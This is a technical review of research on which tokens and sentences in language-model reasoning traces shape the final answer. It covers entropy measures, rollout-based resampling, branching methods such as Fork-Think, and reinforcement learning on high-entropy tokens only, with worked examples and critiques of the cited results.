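# Forking tokens and pivotal sentences in chain-of-thought reasoning traces

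## Reasoning traces, sampling and what it means for a step to matter

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. Models trained to reason often write thousands of words as they restate the problem, try an approach, calculate, go back and try again. Since about 2024, researchers have studied how much different parts of a trace influence the answer. Several groups report that a few words or sentences shift it far more than the rest. Researchers use such findings to explain how models solve problems, to find where a solution went wrong, and to choose which parts of a trace to train on. They disagree about what makes a step important, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

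### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The list of possible tokens is fixed and long: phi-4, a Microsoft model, has room for 100,352 of them according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, which together form the prefix, and computes a score for every token on the list. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

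p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The first token's probability rises to 87 percent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at temperature 2. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many systems first discard the least likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, such as 0.95. Greedy decoding, the equivalent of temperature zero, always takes the most likely token.

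*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's possible responses to a prompt as a tree, with the prompt at the root, a prefix at each branching point and a finished response at each leaf. Each run follows one path. Two runs on the same prompt share a path until they sample different tokens. Each then continues from its own text, so a small early difference can lead to a different method and answer.

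Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services return varying text even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should give the same path every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of this variation to batch size. A server processes each request in a batch with any others that have arrived. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly, which is enough to flip a choice between two nearly tied tokens.

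Randomness mostly helps the research described below. Researchers cut a trace at a chosen point, feed the prefix back in and let the model finish it many times. Each continuation to a final answer is called a rollout, and the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer estimates the prefix's success probability. With 64 rollouts and a true rate of one half, the standard error of this estimate is about six percentage points.

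A step can show an effect only if the outcome is still uncertain, so researchers pick problems that a model solves only some of the time. The phi-4 team searched for influential tokens only in questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and kept ten hard ones that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Their results are therefore weak evidence about problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solves.

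The model takes in its prefix partly through attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and every earlier one, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 1,920 heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers. Each head has its own weights, so one may put nearly all its weight on the preceding word while another concentrates on a sentence several hundred tokens back.

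### Base models, reasoning models and distilled models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a large body of text. Further training turns it into a reasoning model, which writes long traces and reaches more correct answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a base model by rewarding it for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, without showing it any human-written solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its traces also grew longer, and at one stage of training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when going back over earlier steps.

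*Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards the model only if the check succeeds. In DeepSeek-AI's version, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and the algorithm scores each response against the average of its group. If four of the 16 are correct, and correctness alone counts, each correct response scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

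*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives the same reward. If a 4,000-token trace succeeds because of one token, the other 3,999 receive equal credit. This is one practical reason to look for the tokens that matter, since an algorithm that could find them might update on those alone.

In distillation, developers instead collect traces from a strong reasoning model, the teacher, and train another model, usually a smaller one, to predict them token by token. DeepSeek-AI released several models made this way, and Bogdan and colleagues ran their main analyses on one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Because a distilled model learns to imitate its teacher's reasoning, a pattern in its traces may come from the teacher's training rather than its own.

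### Uncertainty, effect and use

A step in a reasoning trace can be called important because the model is uncertain there, because a choice made there changes the answer, or because later text depends on it. Each of these senses has its own family of methods.

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, using only the probabilities at that position. It is low when one token has 99 percent of the probability and much higher when ten tokens share it. Measuring it takes little extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the position, not the word, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another.

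Whether a choice changes the answer depends on what follows it, so researchers resample by generating continuations from each alternative and comparing the resulting answers. Resampling takes far more computation than measuring entropy, but it requires no access to a model's internals. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method to GPT-3.5 using only the model's outputs and token probabilities.

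Researchers study a model's attention to find out which earlier sentences influence later text. Some look for receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences from many later positions. Attention weights alone are weak evidence of influence, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that they do not measure causality. Researchers get stronger evidence by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later tokens change.

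A trace in *Thought Anchors* shows why the distinction matters. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and the success probability climbs steeply. Sentence 32 gives the decimal value, 419,430. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to sentence 32, the effect showed up in sentences 46 and 59, where the model rechecks that value. Later text plainly uses sentence 32, but any correct conversion would give 419,430, and the model had already turned towards the right answer 19 sentences earlier.

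The uncertainty at a token also varies separately from how widely the token's attention spreads over the earlier text. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares the two and reports every combination of high and low. Planning words tended to have high uncertainty and concentrated attention. Some tokens for mathematical operations were easy to predict, but their attention was spread widely across the trace.

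High uncertainty is not a reliable sign that a token matters. A model can be quite unsure whether to write "so" or "thus" even when the choice has no effect on the outcome. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, construct a case in which a position where the model is choosing a connective has higher entropy than one in the middle of a calculation, even though the content after the connective is almost settled and the calculation could go several ways. Low probability is also an unreliable sign. The phi-4 team analysed a solution by GPT-4o in which the word "negative", at a probability of 0.31, changed the likely outcome from failure to success. Many other tokens in the same solution had much lower probabilities but no comparable effect.

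The opposite case, a token that the model was almost certain to write but that changed its chance of success, is rarer than some results suggest. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely each token is. If the model writes a given token 99 percent of the time, writing it can change the true success probability by at most one percentage point.

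In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) search for tokens at which the estimated success probability drops by at least 18 points. They classify 47.9 percent of these tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces as near-certain, using a threshold that implies the model had a probability above 99 percent of choosing them. A token the model was almost sure to choose can hardly cause such a large drop. Noise is the likely explanation, since the team estimated each success probability from 64 rollouts and tested many tokens.

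Replacing a token that the model was nearly certain to choose can greatly change the text that follows. Bigelow and colleagues note that a story about Billy waking up in a hotel would go very differently if someone forced in the word "coconut". But the model would almost never write that word, so they test only alternatives with a fair chance of being sampled.

### Two meanings of "forking token"

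Bigelow and colleagues introduced the concept of a forking token, where swapping in a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. In their example, a model answering a question about the British head of state writes "The current year is", and then either 2021 or 2024. It answers Queen Elizabeth after writing 2021 and King Charles after writing 2024.

Wang and colleagues also use the term "forking token", for a token generated at a position of high entropy, in practice among the top 20 percent. Typical examples are "wait", "however" and "suppose". They argue from further experiments that these positions do act as forks, but they classify a token by its entropy alone, without requiring rollouts to check whether it changed anything.

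Both meanings are still in use, with Papamichalis and Ruane following Wang and colleagues, and *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) following Bigelow and colleagues. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark genuine forks or only model uncertainty, a question that is hard to ask when both meanings share a name.

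From here on, *high-entropy token* means a token generated at one of the most uncertain positions, and *outcome-changing token* means one whose choice measurably shifts the final answer. Various papers call outcome-changing tokens forking, pivotal, critical or cliff tokens, and each term has its own test. A *pivotal sentence* is one with an unusually large measured effect on the answer or on later sentences.

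### Measuring how far the answers move

Success probability records only right and wrong. To capture any change in the answers, including a move from one wrong answer to another, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers a, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose 30 percent of rollouts are correct without a certain sentence and 80 percent are correct with it, and count all wrong answers as a single outcome. If P is the distribution without the sentence and Q is the distribution with it, the divergence is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

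The divergence depends on the order of P and Q, and swapping them in the example gives 0.53. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the sentence first when they compute counterfactual importance, their measure of how far answers shift when a sentence with a different meaning replaces the original. The divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether a sentence makes a correct answer more or less likely. It also becomes infinite if P contains an answer that Q lacks. This can easily happen by chance with only 100 rollouts on each side, so an estimate needs a rule for handling it.

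### Tokens or sentences

A model generates text one token at a time, and a single token can derail a solution. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B is factorising 1,092 and writes a second 7 where a 3 belongs. Most continuations sampled from just before that token reach the right answer, but most sampled from just after it do not. A sentence-level method would flag the line without identifying the wrong digit.

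That precision takes a lot of computing time. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 pairs of a model and a problem, about two and a half hours per trace, even though they stopped early on traces that looked unrecoverable. Computing time grows roughly with the square of a trace's length, because a longer trace has more positions to test and longer rollouts from each. The traces in *Thought Anchors* average 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. For a trace of that length, a hundred rollouts per sentence means about 14,400 rollouts, while a hundred per token would mean about 421,000.

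Bogdan and colleagues also prefer sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and often correspond to one step of the reasoning, whereas a paragraph may contain several. A reader can say what a sentence does, such as proposing a plan or checking a result, but this is difficult for a single token such as a comma.

Sentences are harder to compare than tokens because two sentences can differ in wording but have the same meaning. Replacing a sentence with a paraphrase therefore doesn't test whether its content matters. Bogdan and colleagues convert sentences to numerical vectors and count two as different when their similarity is below the median for all pairs in the data. A sentence's measured importance depends partly on this threshold.

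Compute requirements also tie the choice of unit to the kind of trace. Ko and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models with the thinking mode switched off, while Bogdan and colleagues worked on the long traces of a reasoning model. When a token study and a sentence study disagree, the cause may be the unit or the different kinds of text the models were writing.

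## Finding uncertain tokens by entropy

Because token entropy is so cheap to compute, researchers can measure it at a million positions without running a single rollout.

### The formula

If p_j is the probability of the j-th token on the model's list at position t, the token entropy at that position is

H_t = −Σ_j p_j · ln p_j

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. With phi-4's vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5 nats. Entropy is easier to interpret when converted to the number of equally likely tokens that would produce it, which is e raised to the power of the entropy. An entropy of 0.69 nats corresponds to two equally likely tokens, and 1.61 to five.

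Entropy depends on temperature. The three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.83 at temperature 1, 0.44 at temperature 0.5 and 1.02 at temperature 2. Some studies also calculate entropy from only the most likely tokens, because sampling software often returns only those. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* uses the top 20 and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. A threshold from one study therefore may not suit another.

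The formula doesn't depend on which token the model then writes, so entropy is a property of a position rather than a word. The "entropy of *wait*" is shorthand for the entropy at a position where the model wrote "wait".

### How uncertainty is spread over a trace

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answer the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 in its thinking mode at temperature 1. They collected over a million tokens and computed the entropy at each. About half (50.64 percent) had an entropy below 0.01, which means the most likely token had more than 99.8 percent of the probability. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

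*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar skew in two large collections of mathematical solutions. The most uncertain 0.5 percent of tokens have an entropy of at least about 1.55 in one collection and 1.60 in the other, roughly that of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

These measurements are good evidence that uncertainty is concentrated in a minority of positions, but they don't show that the minority is 20 percent. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.672 because it was the 80th percentile of their data, and about 20 percent of tokens lie above the 80th percentile in any data. *ARES* (2025), which uses high-entropy tokens to decide how long a model should reason, takes the top 5 percent instead.

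### Which words rank highest and lowest

To find out which kinds of token the model was unsure about, Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each token, left out tokens that occurred 100 times or fewer, and listed the 100 with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The highest-entropy tokens are largely connecting words that mark a contrast or change of direction ("wait", "however", "unless"), a continuation ("thus", "also") or a cause ("since", "because"). Words that introduce an assumption or definition, such as "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", also rank high. The lowest-entropy tokens are word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found much the same two groups in the output of another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

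Wang and colleagues interpret the top group as the points where the model chooses a direction and the bottom group as the text that carries it out. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, also associate "wait", "however" and "think again" with low confidence, but they argue that a run of such tokens disrupts the reasoning and leads to errors. They discard traces with very uncertain stretches before taking a vote on the answer. The word list is compatible with both views because it shows only where the model was uncertain, not what followed.

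An average per word also hides differences between occurrences. *ReSET* (2026) divides traces into steps and reports that the same kind of token has higher entropy in an uncertain step than in a confident one. Even mathematical symbols that are normally predictable can exceed a fixed threshold. *ARES* avoids some of this by counting a high-entropy token only if it is on a list of reasoning words, which a GPT model helped compile. The list makes the count easier to interpret, but it also guarantees that the counted tokens will be words like "but" and "therefore".

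### Changing the temperature at uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether high-entropy positions act as forks by varying the sampling temperature. They sampled the next token at temperature T_high when the entropy was above 0.672, and at T_low when it was 0.672 or below. They varied each temperature in turn while keeping the other at 1, and compared average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

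Lowering T_high reduced the scores much more than lowering T_low. Moderately raising T_high improved them, whereas raising T_low led to far worse scores and could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from extra randomness at uncertain positions because it can then branch into different lines of reasoning.

Part of this contrast would appear even if the uncertain positions had no special role. If the right token has 99.9 percent of the probability and a thousand unsuitable tokens share the rest equally, sampling at temperature 2 cuts the right token's share to about 50 percent. T_low applies to about 80 percent of positions, many of them close to certain, so a high T_low quickly ruins the text. Lowering T_low does little because the model already picks the most likely token nearly every time.

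Lowering T_high, on the other hand, removes most of the randomness from sampling, so it approaches greedy decoding. Some models perform worse that way. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 50.0 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with greedy decoding and 68.7 percent with ordinary sampling. A model built by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into the same base model scored 80.0 percent both ways. The greedy runs used a slightly different prompt, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the harm from lowering T_high may depend on the model.

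*ReSET* repeats the split with a model whose numbers were compressed to four bits. This compression makes the model more likely to sample a wrong token where the right one should be nearly certain. The consistent gains came from lowering T_low, and changing T_high brought little benefit beyond that of a moderate increase. A moderately higher T_high did no harm in either experiment, but the temperature worth adjusting was different in each.

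Sampling at high temperatures can also reduce mathematical accuracy, which Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) attribute in *Control the Temperature* to wrong continuations at sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier on problems with checkable answers to predict where random sampling is likely to cause an error, and their system switches to greedy decoding at those positions. The switch depends on the predicted risk of error, which high entropy may or may not indicate.

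Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that, for the model they tested, randomness is more useful at high-entropy positions than elsewhere. But the experiment changes all of those positions at once, about a fifth of the trace, so a few of them might account for the whole effect. Finding out which ones matter requires rollouts from individual tokens. The team instead went on to train models on high-entropy tokens alone.

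### Why entropy is not importance

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus". The entropy is 0.69, which puts the position in the top 20 percent by Wang and colleagues' threshold, but either word may lead to the same answer. Later in the trace, the model has a 95 percent chance of writing "add" and a 5 percent chance of writing "multiply". The entropy is only 0.20, but this choice decides the answer if adding is right and multiplying is wrong.

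Entropy limits how much a choice of token can matter on average. The effect of a single token can be measured as the KL divergence between the distribution of final answers after it and the distribution before it. The average of this divergence over all the tokens the model might write, weighted by their probabilities, is the mutual information between the token and the answer, which can't exceed the entropy at that position. If "add" always leads to the right answer and "multiply" always to a wrong one, the average is 0.20 nats, equal to the entropy. For "so" and "thus", the average is zero even though the entropy is 0.69 nats.

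Entropy is therefore more useful for ruling tokens out than for picking the important ones. A choice at any position with entropy below 0.01 can shift the answers only slightly on average. But the choice between "add" and "multiply" falls in the middle 29 percent, so a method that keeps only the top 20 percent would miss it.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* examines a different kind of importance, whether the uncertain parts of a finished trace contain what the model needs for its answer. The experiment keeps only some of the trace's sentences, in their original order, and makes the model answer immediately. On the 2025 AIME problems, keeping the sentences with the highest average entropy gave lower accuracy than keeping random ones for all six models tested. Averaged across the different amounts of text kept, the gap was roughly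 six to eight percent of the accuracy with the full trace. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences was not reliably better than keeping random ones.

The result was different for individual tokens. The researchers kept a fraction of the tokens and restored their internal activations from the full trace. Low-entropy tokens worked well for mathematics, but only because many of them were numbers. Numbers alone, at 10 to 20 percent of the trace, recovered almost all the accuracy. Low-entropy tokens without the numbers did worse than a random selection on one mathematics benchmark. When the next token must be a digit, a model has only ten options, which helps explain why digits have low entropy even though they carry much of the content.

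This is strong evidence against using entropy to decide which text to delete, but weaker evidence against the claim that high-entropy tokens are forks, because a word like "suppose" may send a solution in a new direction and still be useless to a model that already has the results of the calculation.

### Branching from a chosen token

One way to use uncertain tokens is to sample alternatives to them. Parallel thinking, a common method for hard problems, samples many complete traces from the prompt and takes the most frequent answer. Fork-Think, a method by Al-Khalili and colleagues, instead has the model write the first 2,048 tokens greedily, then cuts the text just before the token where the model was least confident. It samples 32 continuations from there and takes the most frequent answer. It measures confidence by averaging the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens.

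They compared this with 32 traces sampled from the start and ran each experiment five times. The table gives the percent accuracy for parallel thinking, followed by Fork-Think. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-8B is the distilled model that did equally well with greedy decoding.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 81.8 | 75.4 → 75.6 | 62.1 → 63.2 |
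| DeepSeek-8B | 86.0 → 86.0 | 83.3 → 82.4 | 66.9 → 62.1 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 77.8 → 77.0 | 62.6 → 66.6 | 67.3 → 70.1 |

Each AIME year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and only one of the six AIME differences is larger than that. The largest change in the table is a drop of 4.8 points for DeepSeek-8B on GPQA. Fork-Think's clearer benefit is that it used 3 to 30 percent fewer tokens. Sharing the opening among the continuations explains only part of this reduction. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, sharing accounts for at most 1.9 million of the 6 million tokens saved, so the continuations must also have been shorter.

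The choice of token probably doesn't matter much to these results. Al-Khalili and colleagues also tried branching at the position with the highest value of their measure instead of the lowest. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, both versions scored 86.0 percent, as did a third that branched at the position with the highest entropy. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the lowest and highest values gave 75.6 and 75.7 percent. The main exception was Phi-4 Reasoning Plus on AIME 2024, where they gave 77.3 and 67.8 percent. Small differences are unsurprising because the continuations can still diverge at every uncertain position after the cut.

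The team also found that accuracy was often higher when branching happened later in the opening. But each problem has only one branching point, so the early and late groups contain different problems, and differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

### Why Fork-Think finds digits and operators

The ten most common branching tokens that Al-Khalili and colleagues list are a, (x, b, =, −, +, 5, 2, 4 and 1. These are variables, operators and digits, with no connecting words among them. On AIME 2024, 83 percent of the branching points came in the middle of a key reasoning step, such as an equation, or just after one. They argue that a sign or an operator can decide whether a solution stays correct. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the answers that followed different tokens at these positions.

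The selection rule may explain much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' list. The measure comes from Fu and colleagues, who define confidence as

C = −(1/k) · Σ_j ln p_j

where the sum runs over the k likeliest tokens. As *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains, when one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, so C is high when the model is sure. Al-Khalili and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign and then pick the position with the lowest value. With two tokens, an even split gives −0.69 and a 95/5 split gives −1.52, so the formula as printed picks the position where the model is *more* certain.

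Unless Fork-Think's code restores the minus sign, the method branches at some of the most predictable positions in the text. Wang and colleagues also found parts of formulas at such positions. The token counts are some indirect evidence for this. In five of the six combinations of model and AIME year, the highest-entropy version's token count was closer to the highest-value version's than to the lowest-value version's.

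Even with the sign corrected, the measure can disagree with entropy, because it gives the tenth most likely token as much weight as the first. Suppose "so" and "thus" split nearly all the probability evenly, and the next eight tokens have one chance in a million each. Then C is about 11. At another position, one token has 90 percent and nine others share the rest equally, so C is about 4. By this measure the model is much less confident at the second position, although entropy is lower there (0.54, compared with 0.69 at the first).

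The two lists also use different measures. Wang and colleagues rank tokens by average entropy, while Al-Khalili and colleagues count how often each token appears at a selected position. If the equals sign occurs 20,000 times and 2 percent of those positions are uncertain, it has 400 uncertain positions, while a word like "unless" that occurs 150 times, with 80 percent uncertain, has only 120. "Unless" would rank far above the equals sign by average entropy but well below it by count.

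The two studies also used different models and text. Wang and colleagues used complete sampled traces from Qwen3-8B, whereas Al-Khalili and colleagues pooled three models, including Qwen3-8B, and searched only the greedy openings. With one branching point per problem, Al-Khalili and colleagues' list comes from about 180 positions, compared with more than a million tokens for Wang and colleagues' list of connectors.

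## Reinforcement learning on high-entropy tokens only

RLVR normally gives every token in a response the same credit for the final answer. Wang and colleagues trained only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Their largest model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 than it did with ordinary training. Later teams have had mixed results with the same rule, and some have proposed other ways to choose the tokens.

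### From a group of responses to an update

Wang and colleagues started from DAPO, an algorithm that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University describe in *DAPO* (2025). It modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek-AI used to train R1. Both algorithms compare the reward R_i of response i with the average for its group of responses to the same question. The result is the response's advantage:

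A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token in the response gets this advantage.

The model goes through each batch of responses in several updates. After the first, it is no longer quite the model that wrote them, so the algorithm tracks a ratio r for each token: its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training tries to maximise

J = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_t min( r_it · A_i, clip(r_it, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A_i )

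where N is the number of tokens in all the responses, and "clip" forces the ratio into the range between the two limits. If the advantage is positive, raising the ratio above 1 + ε_high gains nothing, so the token stops affecting the update. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. This keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

GRPO usually sets both limits to 0.2. As *DAPO* explains, this restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28. It also replaces questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since those responses have zero advantage. It weights every token equally, whereas GRPO averages within each response first, which gives tokens in long responses less weight. It also penalises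 responses that approach the length limit and drops a term that kept the model close to its starting point. For Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 30 percent for plain GRPO.

### The entropy mask

Wang and colleagues multiply each token's term in this formula by 1 if the token's entropy is in the top 20 percent of the batch and by 0 otherwise. The lower-entropy tokens stay in the text and the reward still depends on them, but their terms don't contribute to the update. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *CreditFilter* that the released code picks a new top 20 percent at every update, from 32 responses at a time.

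To see the effect in a small batch, suppose the question is 3 × 4 + 2, and the model writes "Multiply first: 14." and "Add first: 18." The rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Assume only two tokens are possible at each position. At the first update every ratio is 1, so by the softmax formula the push on a written token's score is A · (1 − p), where A is the token's advantage and p is its probability. The table omits the division by N, which is the same for all ten tokens.

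| Token | Probability | Entropy | Push | In top 20 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.40 | yes |
| first | 0.90 | 0.33 | +0.10 | no |
| : | 0.999 | 0.01 | +0.001 | no |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.06 | +0.01 | no |
| . | 0.999 | 0.01 | +0.001 | no |
| Add | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.60 | yes |
| first | 0.90 | 0.33 | −0.10 | no |
| : | 0.999 | 0.01 | −0.001 | no |
| 18 | 0.99 | 0.06 | −0.01 | no |
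| . | 0.999 | 0.01 | −0.001 | no |

"Multiply" and "Add" have the same entropy because both follow the same prompt. The mask keeps both, and training makes "Multiply" more likely and "Add" less likely. Later updates on this batch stop raising the probability of "Multiply" once it passes 76.8 percent (1.28 × 60), and stop lowering the probability of "Add" once it falls below 32 percent (0.8 × 40).

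In this example, the mask ignores 80 percent of the tokens, but the two that remain account for 82 percent of the total push, because a token that the model was nearly certain to write barely changes its own score. The mask also removes any unlikely token at a position where the model was confident, even though that token would get a push of nearly full size.

### Results on Qwen3 base models

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with and without the mask, keeping all other settings the same. They tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem. The table gives percent accuracy after training on all tokens, then after training on only the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy.

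| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.33 → 34.58 | 25.42 → 26.25 | 53.71 → 54.23 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| 14B | 45.21 → 50.42 | 38.13 → 42.92 | 61.40 → 64.39 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32B | 55.83 → 63.54 | 45.63 → 56.67 | 66.59 → 70.69 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The gains on AIME 2025 are 0.83, 4.79 and 11.04 points, and those on the six-benchmark average are 0.53, 2.99 and 4.10. The method scored lower in only one of the 18 comparisons, the 8B model on AMC 2023. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method works better on larger models.

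The evidence for that trend is three pairs of scores, reported without the spread across repeated runs. The gain of 0.83 points is four more correct responses out of 480, and the gain of 11.04 points is 53 more. The two years of AIME, with 60 problems in total, supply about three quarters of the 32B model's average gain.

Repeated runs can differ a lot. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary DAPO three times, changing only the order of the training problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025. If larger models vary as much, the 14B gains could be partly luck, though the 32B gain on AIME 2025 is harder to explain that way.

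Wang and colleagues also varied the share of high-entropy tokens used for training. The 8B model did about equally well with 10, 20 and 50 percent. For the two larger models, going from 20 to 10 percent lowered accuracy slightly, and going from 20 to 100 percent lowered it much more. These results don't establish 20 percent as the right share, and Wang and colleagues note that another setup may need a different one. Training the 8B model on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy made it much worse, which fits the small pushes in the example above.

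Further training with a longer response limit (29,696 tokens instead of 20,480) raised the masked 32B model's score on AIME 2024 from 63.54 to 68.12 percent. The team extended only the masked model, so the result can't show whether the mask helps more with longer responses. They also tested the 32B models, which they had trained only on mathematics, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Both the 10 and 20 percent versions beat full-token training, although the team smoothed the accuracy curves because they were noisy.

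### The exploration explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask helps a model explore. A model that becomes certain too early writes nearly the same response every time, and when all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, their advantages are zero. In their runs, training on the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy kept average entropy higher than training on the top 10, 50 or 100 percent, from early in training until accuracy began to level off. Training on the lowest 80 percent sharply reduced average entropy.

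This shows that entropy and accuracy were correlated, but not that one caused the other. The mask also kept entropy higher in the 8B model, whose accuracy barely improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity to benefit, but they did not test this separately.

Higher entropy may also come from incorrect responses. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares six training objectives at two model sizes and reports that failed responses keep higher token entropy. Average entropy did not consistently predict which objective performed better. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, average entropy in one ordinary DAPO run rose above 3 nats after step 263 and stayed there. That model finished behind one whose entropy was mostly between 0.7 and 2.2 nats over a long stretch of training.

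The longer responses might explain some of the gains, since extra steps give a model more chances to catch an error. But across the three models, larger increases in length didn't always come with larger gains in accuracy. Average length grew by 61 percent at 14B but only 24 percent at 32B, where the accuracy gain was largest.

A simpler explanation is that most of what the model can learn is at the uncertain positions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* argues that learning whether a response succeeded can't, on average, change the probabilities much at a low-entropy position. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a model's probabilities at 2,048 positions before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The 10 percent of positions with the highest entropy account for 70.3 percent of the change, and the upper half for 99.8 percent. This explains why the mask does little harm, but not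 why removing the remaining small updates would improve a model by several points.

### Planning tokens and high-entropy tokens

If high-entropy tokens matter because they set the direction of the reasoning, another way to find important tokens is to look for phrases that signal a direction. A separate team, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), did this in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They extracted all sequences of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions, converted them to vectors, and clustered those with similar meanings. They then kept the 20 percent of clusters that appeared in the most solutions. They call any token in one of the resulting phrases, such as "let's try a different approach" or "we can use the fact that", a planning token, and every other token an execution token.

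The method relies on the idea that phrases for directing a solution recur across many problems, while calculations are specific to one. But some common phrases are not plans, and the published list includes "okay", "the problem says" and "it seems". It also includes single words such as "so", "but", "wait" and "however", although the procedure extracts only longer sequences. Several of these words were also at the top of the previous section's list of high-entropy tokens.

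Wang, Xu and colleagues define high-entropy tokens as the top 30 percent by entropy instead of the top 20. More than half of the planning tokens were in this group, but fewer than 10 percent of the tokens in the group were planning tokens. The researchers conclude that entropy is a poor proxy for strategic function, because most high-entropy tokens are variations in phrasing or calculation.

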